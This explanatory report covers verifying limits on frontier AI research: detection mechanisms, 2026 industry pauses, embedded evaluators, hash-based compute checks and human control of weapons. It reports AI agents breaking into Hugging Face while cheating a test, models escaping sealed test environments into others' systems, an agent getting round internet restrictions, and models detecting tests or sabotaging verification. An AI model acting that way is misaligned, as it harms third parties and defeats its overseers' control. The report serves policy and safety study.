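Scher has three kinds of violator in mind. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centres and excellent security. A known developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be very capable but would generally obey the law. Academics and small groups might carry on out of conviction, though he expects them to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI. His 28 mechanisms fall into four groups:

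| Purpose | Number | Examples | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, espionage, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little else to see |
| Watching declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring software on employees' computers | Inspectors must be sure they are seeing all the work |
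| Checking what declared chips do | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, screening what people ask models to do | Hidden chips escape it |
| Keeping research tools from spreading | 3 | Guarding algorithms and models that can do AI research | Algorithms are small, and states have good spies |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, as Scher acknowledges. They include all three in the last group.

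If researchers at declared organisations had to register their plans in advance, an unregistered experiment would be a violation whatever its purpose, much as a radar in the wrong place was under the 1972 treaty. Inspectors could also test a developer's models periodically. An unexplained jump in ability would suggest somebody had broken the rules on chips or on research. But nobody can predict precisely how good a model should be, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so Scher would treat a jump only as a reason to investigate.

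Another idea is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way. This requires few resources and might deter a company whose staff fear prosecution. Scher concedes that it would not work against a highly competent adversary, who could presumably find five people willing to lie.

### Research on eight chips

Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight or nine American homes. The largest AI data centres draw close to 1,000 megawatts, roughly 100,000 times more. Scher knows of no method that could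 reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

Measured by total computation, Barnett's dividing line was around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s could do that many in about a day and a half at the rate the draft treaty assumes. The treaty's monitoring thresholds are 16 chips and 10²² operations, so a researcher could develop such a method while staying below both. Only the ban on research would forbid it, and a verifier would have very little physical evidence to look for.

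Still, Barnett's finding leaves about half of the innovations above the threshold. Many ideas that do well in small experiments also fail in large ones, and Scher cites evidence that some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A secret team would therefore eventually want a large cluster to test its method. Inspectors reviewing the training code on all large clusters could notice a method that nobody had published or declared. Scher counts this among the most valuable checks, but it would fail against a government that also had a large hidden data centre.

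He concludes that hidden data centres are the hardest problem, and that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find covert projects. For declared developers, he prefers automated checks that could pass a case to a human only when something looked wrong. These rankings are informal, and he is unsure how easy verification would be. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Prison is a good deterrent for a company's researchers but does little to deter people whose government has ordered the work.

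### When AI systems do the research

At present, a verifier could keep track of the researchers. Scher estimates that, overall, tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for interviews and employment records to cover many of them. This method depends on people continuing to do the research.

Developers say that their AI systems are doing more of their research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

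These figures are hard to interpret, and they don't mean that Anthropic could do the same research with 26% fewer people. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work, and people still supervised that work. A model can also write most of a program while a person makes the few decisions that matter. OpenAI's "intern" works under human direction, and Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

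If the trend continues, though, a secret project could have a much smaller human staff. If each member has a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in any year, a team of 200 has a 63% chance of exposure within five years, but a team of 20 has only about a 10% chance. The census of missing specialists that Feld proposed in 1960 would also miss most of the workforce, which would be software. Scher thinks secret research now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems are good enough.

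Automation also makes it harder to tell what a declared site is doing. A developer that is allowed to run its existing models could use one to design a better training method, so the same chips would be serving an old model and doing banned research. Inspectors would have to screen the model's instructions and answers to know what it was being used for.

Automation could help a verifier with that kind of screening. Few people would accept an inspector reading everything a scientist writes, but Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring an AI system that closely. A company can also record everything the system does, but these records would help only at sites the verifier knew about.

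### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work, which gives an idea of what a verifier would face. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached the internet from test environments that were meant to be sealed, and had got into other organisations' real systems.

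OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of the GPT-6 Astra release. Axios reported that the company had also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

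An outsider would have had trouble even establishing what these promises covered. Only Anthropic could say which environments were "higher-risk", and only OpenAI could say which runs were for deployment. In OpenAI's September statement, "with tool-use" might have applied to all three activities or just to inference. The press took the statement to mean that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models.

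Checking was harder still because both companies continued serving customers, so satellites and power meters would have shown busy data centres whether or not they kept their word. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The public could confirm that the model never came out, but a company can keep training a model that it doesn't sell. The best outside evidence would probably have been an employee saying that the training runs had continued.

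There is no particular reason to think either company lied. They had no agreement to break, and announcing a pause drew attention to their failures. But a competitor that can't confirm a pause has less reason to join it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and made evaluators inside the companies the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access". The main argument for embedding evaluators, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release, while the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development.

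By late November the arrangements were these:

| Company | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI | Assessing risks, with six staff in Anthropic's offices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Testing models and whether they behave as intended |
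| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Finding out whether models try to undermine human control, with six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviewing the company's own tests of model behaviour for six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing models while they are in training |

METR's team at Anthropic has the most freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team can use internal systems much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly object to redactions. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, although Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share the architecture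 when the stakes justify it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees who might reveal a broken promise. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

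Evaluators' freedom to choose which jobs to inspect would matter a great deal in checking a pause. If 1% of a developer's research jobs broke the rules, evaluators who could open any job would probably find a violation within a few hundred, while those who could open only the jobs relevant to an agreed assignment might never find one.

None of the assignments in the table is to check whether a company has stopped something. METR's team at Anthropic could probably tell if a large training run was under way by working in the building, but reporting the details would be harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing and training as an example of what the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive. The public might therefore learn METR's conclusion without the figures behind it.

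A trusted intermediary of this kind could come close to a non-intrusive test, because it would see the secrets and report only the verdict, but the parties relying on that verdict would have to trust it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit chosen by an American company. Scher's model for resident auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The government appoints those inspectors, and under an international agreement Scher would have the verification authority provide the auditors.

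The White House accord of 29 September has not solved the problem of checking limits on AI research. Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised internal controls and independent outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. An auditor could find those controls excellent while the company continued research that a treaty would ban.

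Courts may uncover more because, unlike METR, a judge in a lawsuit can order a company to hand over internal records. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general said were about 80 incidents of lost control.

### Checking declared chips without reading the secrets

Several groups of researchers, including Harack and colleagues in 2025, have looked for technical checks that would not depend on trusting an auditor. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes one for rivals such as the United States and China. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The system would work like this:

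1. Simple devices on the network cables, called taps, record the data going into and out of the AI servers.
2. The taps calculate a hash of each record and send only the hash to the verifier. The developer keeps the record itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. The developer can't substitute a harmless record, because its hash would not match.
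4. The developer puts the chosen records into a sealed set of computers on its own site, with no connection to the outside. These repeat the original computation to confirm that the record is genuine, then check it against the rules.
5. The sealed computers give the verifier an answer in a form that both sides have agreed beforehand, such as whether the work complied.

Repeating the computation would reveal secret training as well as false records. If a developer claimed to be running an approved model but had altered it, rerunning the approved model would not reproduce the recorded answers.

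Suppose a data centre handles a billion jobs a day, 1,000 of them forbidden, and the system checks a million at random. It has a 63% chance of catching at least one forbidden job on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. Cankaya argues that this system is much easier to defend than one that must block every attack, because a cheat has to evade detection every time.

The calculations would run on several machines from different suppliers and the parties would compare the results, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The parties would still need to guard the building, because otherwise somebody could run a cable around the taps. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters and what equipment they touch, sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals, and random inspections of the wiring.

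In Field Test 34, inspectors judged better when they saw more, but they also learned more secrets. For declared chips, the sealed computers could examine everything in a record and show inspectors only the answer, which would be very close to a non-intrusive test.

Nobody has shown that the whole system works, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts could find its mistakes. The aim is to fit the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. An attacker could practise on a copy of the equipment before attacking the real one. Scher says that checks on chip use still need significant research, but that governments could set up whistleblower schemes, interviews and signed statements fairly easily.

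False alarms are another problem. If one honest record in a million fails because of a software fault or a stray chip error, a system that checks a million records a day will produce about one false alarm a day. A government that treated every alarm as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, and Cankaya cites the mistaken judgements about Iraq as a warning. But if the verifier dismissed every alarm as a fault, it could miss real cheating. Under the draft, the parties would agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, but the draft does not specify the procedure.

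The sealed computers also need a rule they can apply. "Run only these approved models" is fairly clear, but a ban on research that advances frontier AI is much harder to apply, because the same few lines of code might fix a fault or introduce a better training method. Scher suggests that an AI system could review the code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But a developer might trick the reviewing system, or the system might try to sabotage verification.

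An undeclared site would have no tap running. Using an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small hidden cluster running a stolen copy of a capable model could be used to devise experiments and carry out some of them. Good checks on declared chips would still make it harder to use the results at scale, but they would not show how far the hidden work had progressed.

### Keeping a human in command of weapons

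The United States and China are far from installing such a system. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they could not agree on a name for the talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

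Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The details of the incident channel were still to come. The announcements mention neither inspections nor a limit on AI research. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

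Bessent reported one substantive promise from Shenzhen. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Nobody has said how either country would check this, which would be hard because a drone that fires by itself can look exactly like one that waits for an order.

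Mittelsteadt (2021) made an older proposal for this kind of rule in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Inspectors would examine only the part of a weapon that matters, which for a drone would be the subsystem that releases its weapons. The owner would open that subsystem's software to inspectors and keep the rest closed, including the operating system and anything else it considered secret. Inspectors would assume that the closed parts contained AI.

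The inspectors would then trace where the weapons subsystem gets its instructions. The drone would pass if an order to fire could come only from a human operator, through software the inspectors had read, and fail if the order could come from a closed part, since AI might be giving it. Mittelsteadt would route all instructions through a small checkpoint program that is easy for inspectors to understand. The program might let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but block it from ordering an attack.

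This method would protect secrets because inspectors would not need to understand the AI. But existing weapons are not built for it, and rearranging their software could take many years. Inspectors could look for AI chips instead, which would reveal less about the design, but small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors.

The owner could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt again proposes using hashes. Inspectors would record the hash of the approved code and, on later visits, check that the installed code still matches it. Alternatively, a device on the drone could calculate the hash from time to time and broadcast it, though an army might not want a drone to broadcast anything during a war.

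Even a perfect inspection would show only how an order to fire reaches the drone. If an AI system picks 100 targets an hour and an officer approves each one after a glance, every drone would pass because every order to fire comes from a human. To find out whether officers really decide, a verifier would have to examine how many officers there are, how much time they get, and what their exercises teach them to do when they disagree with the system.
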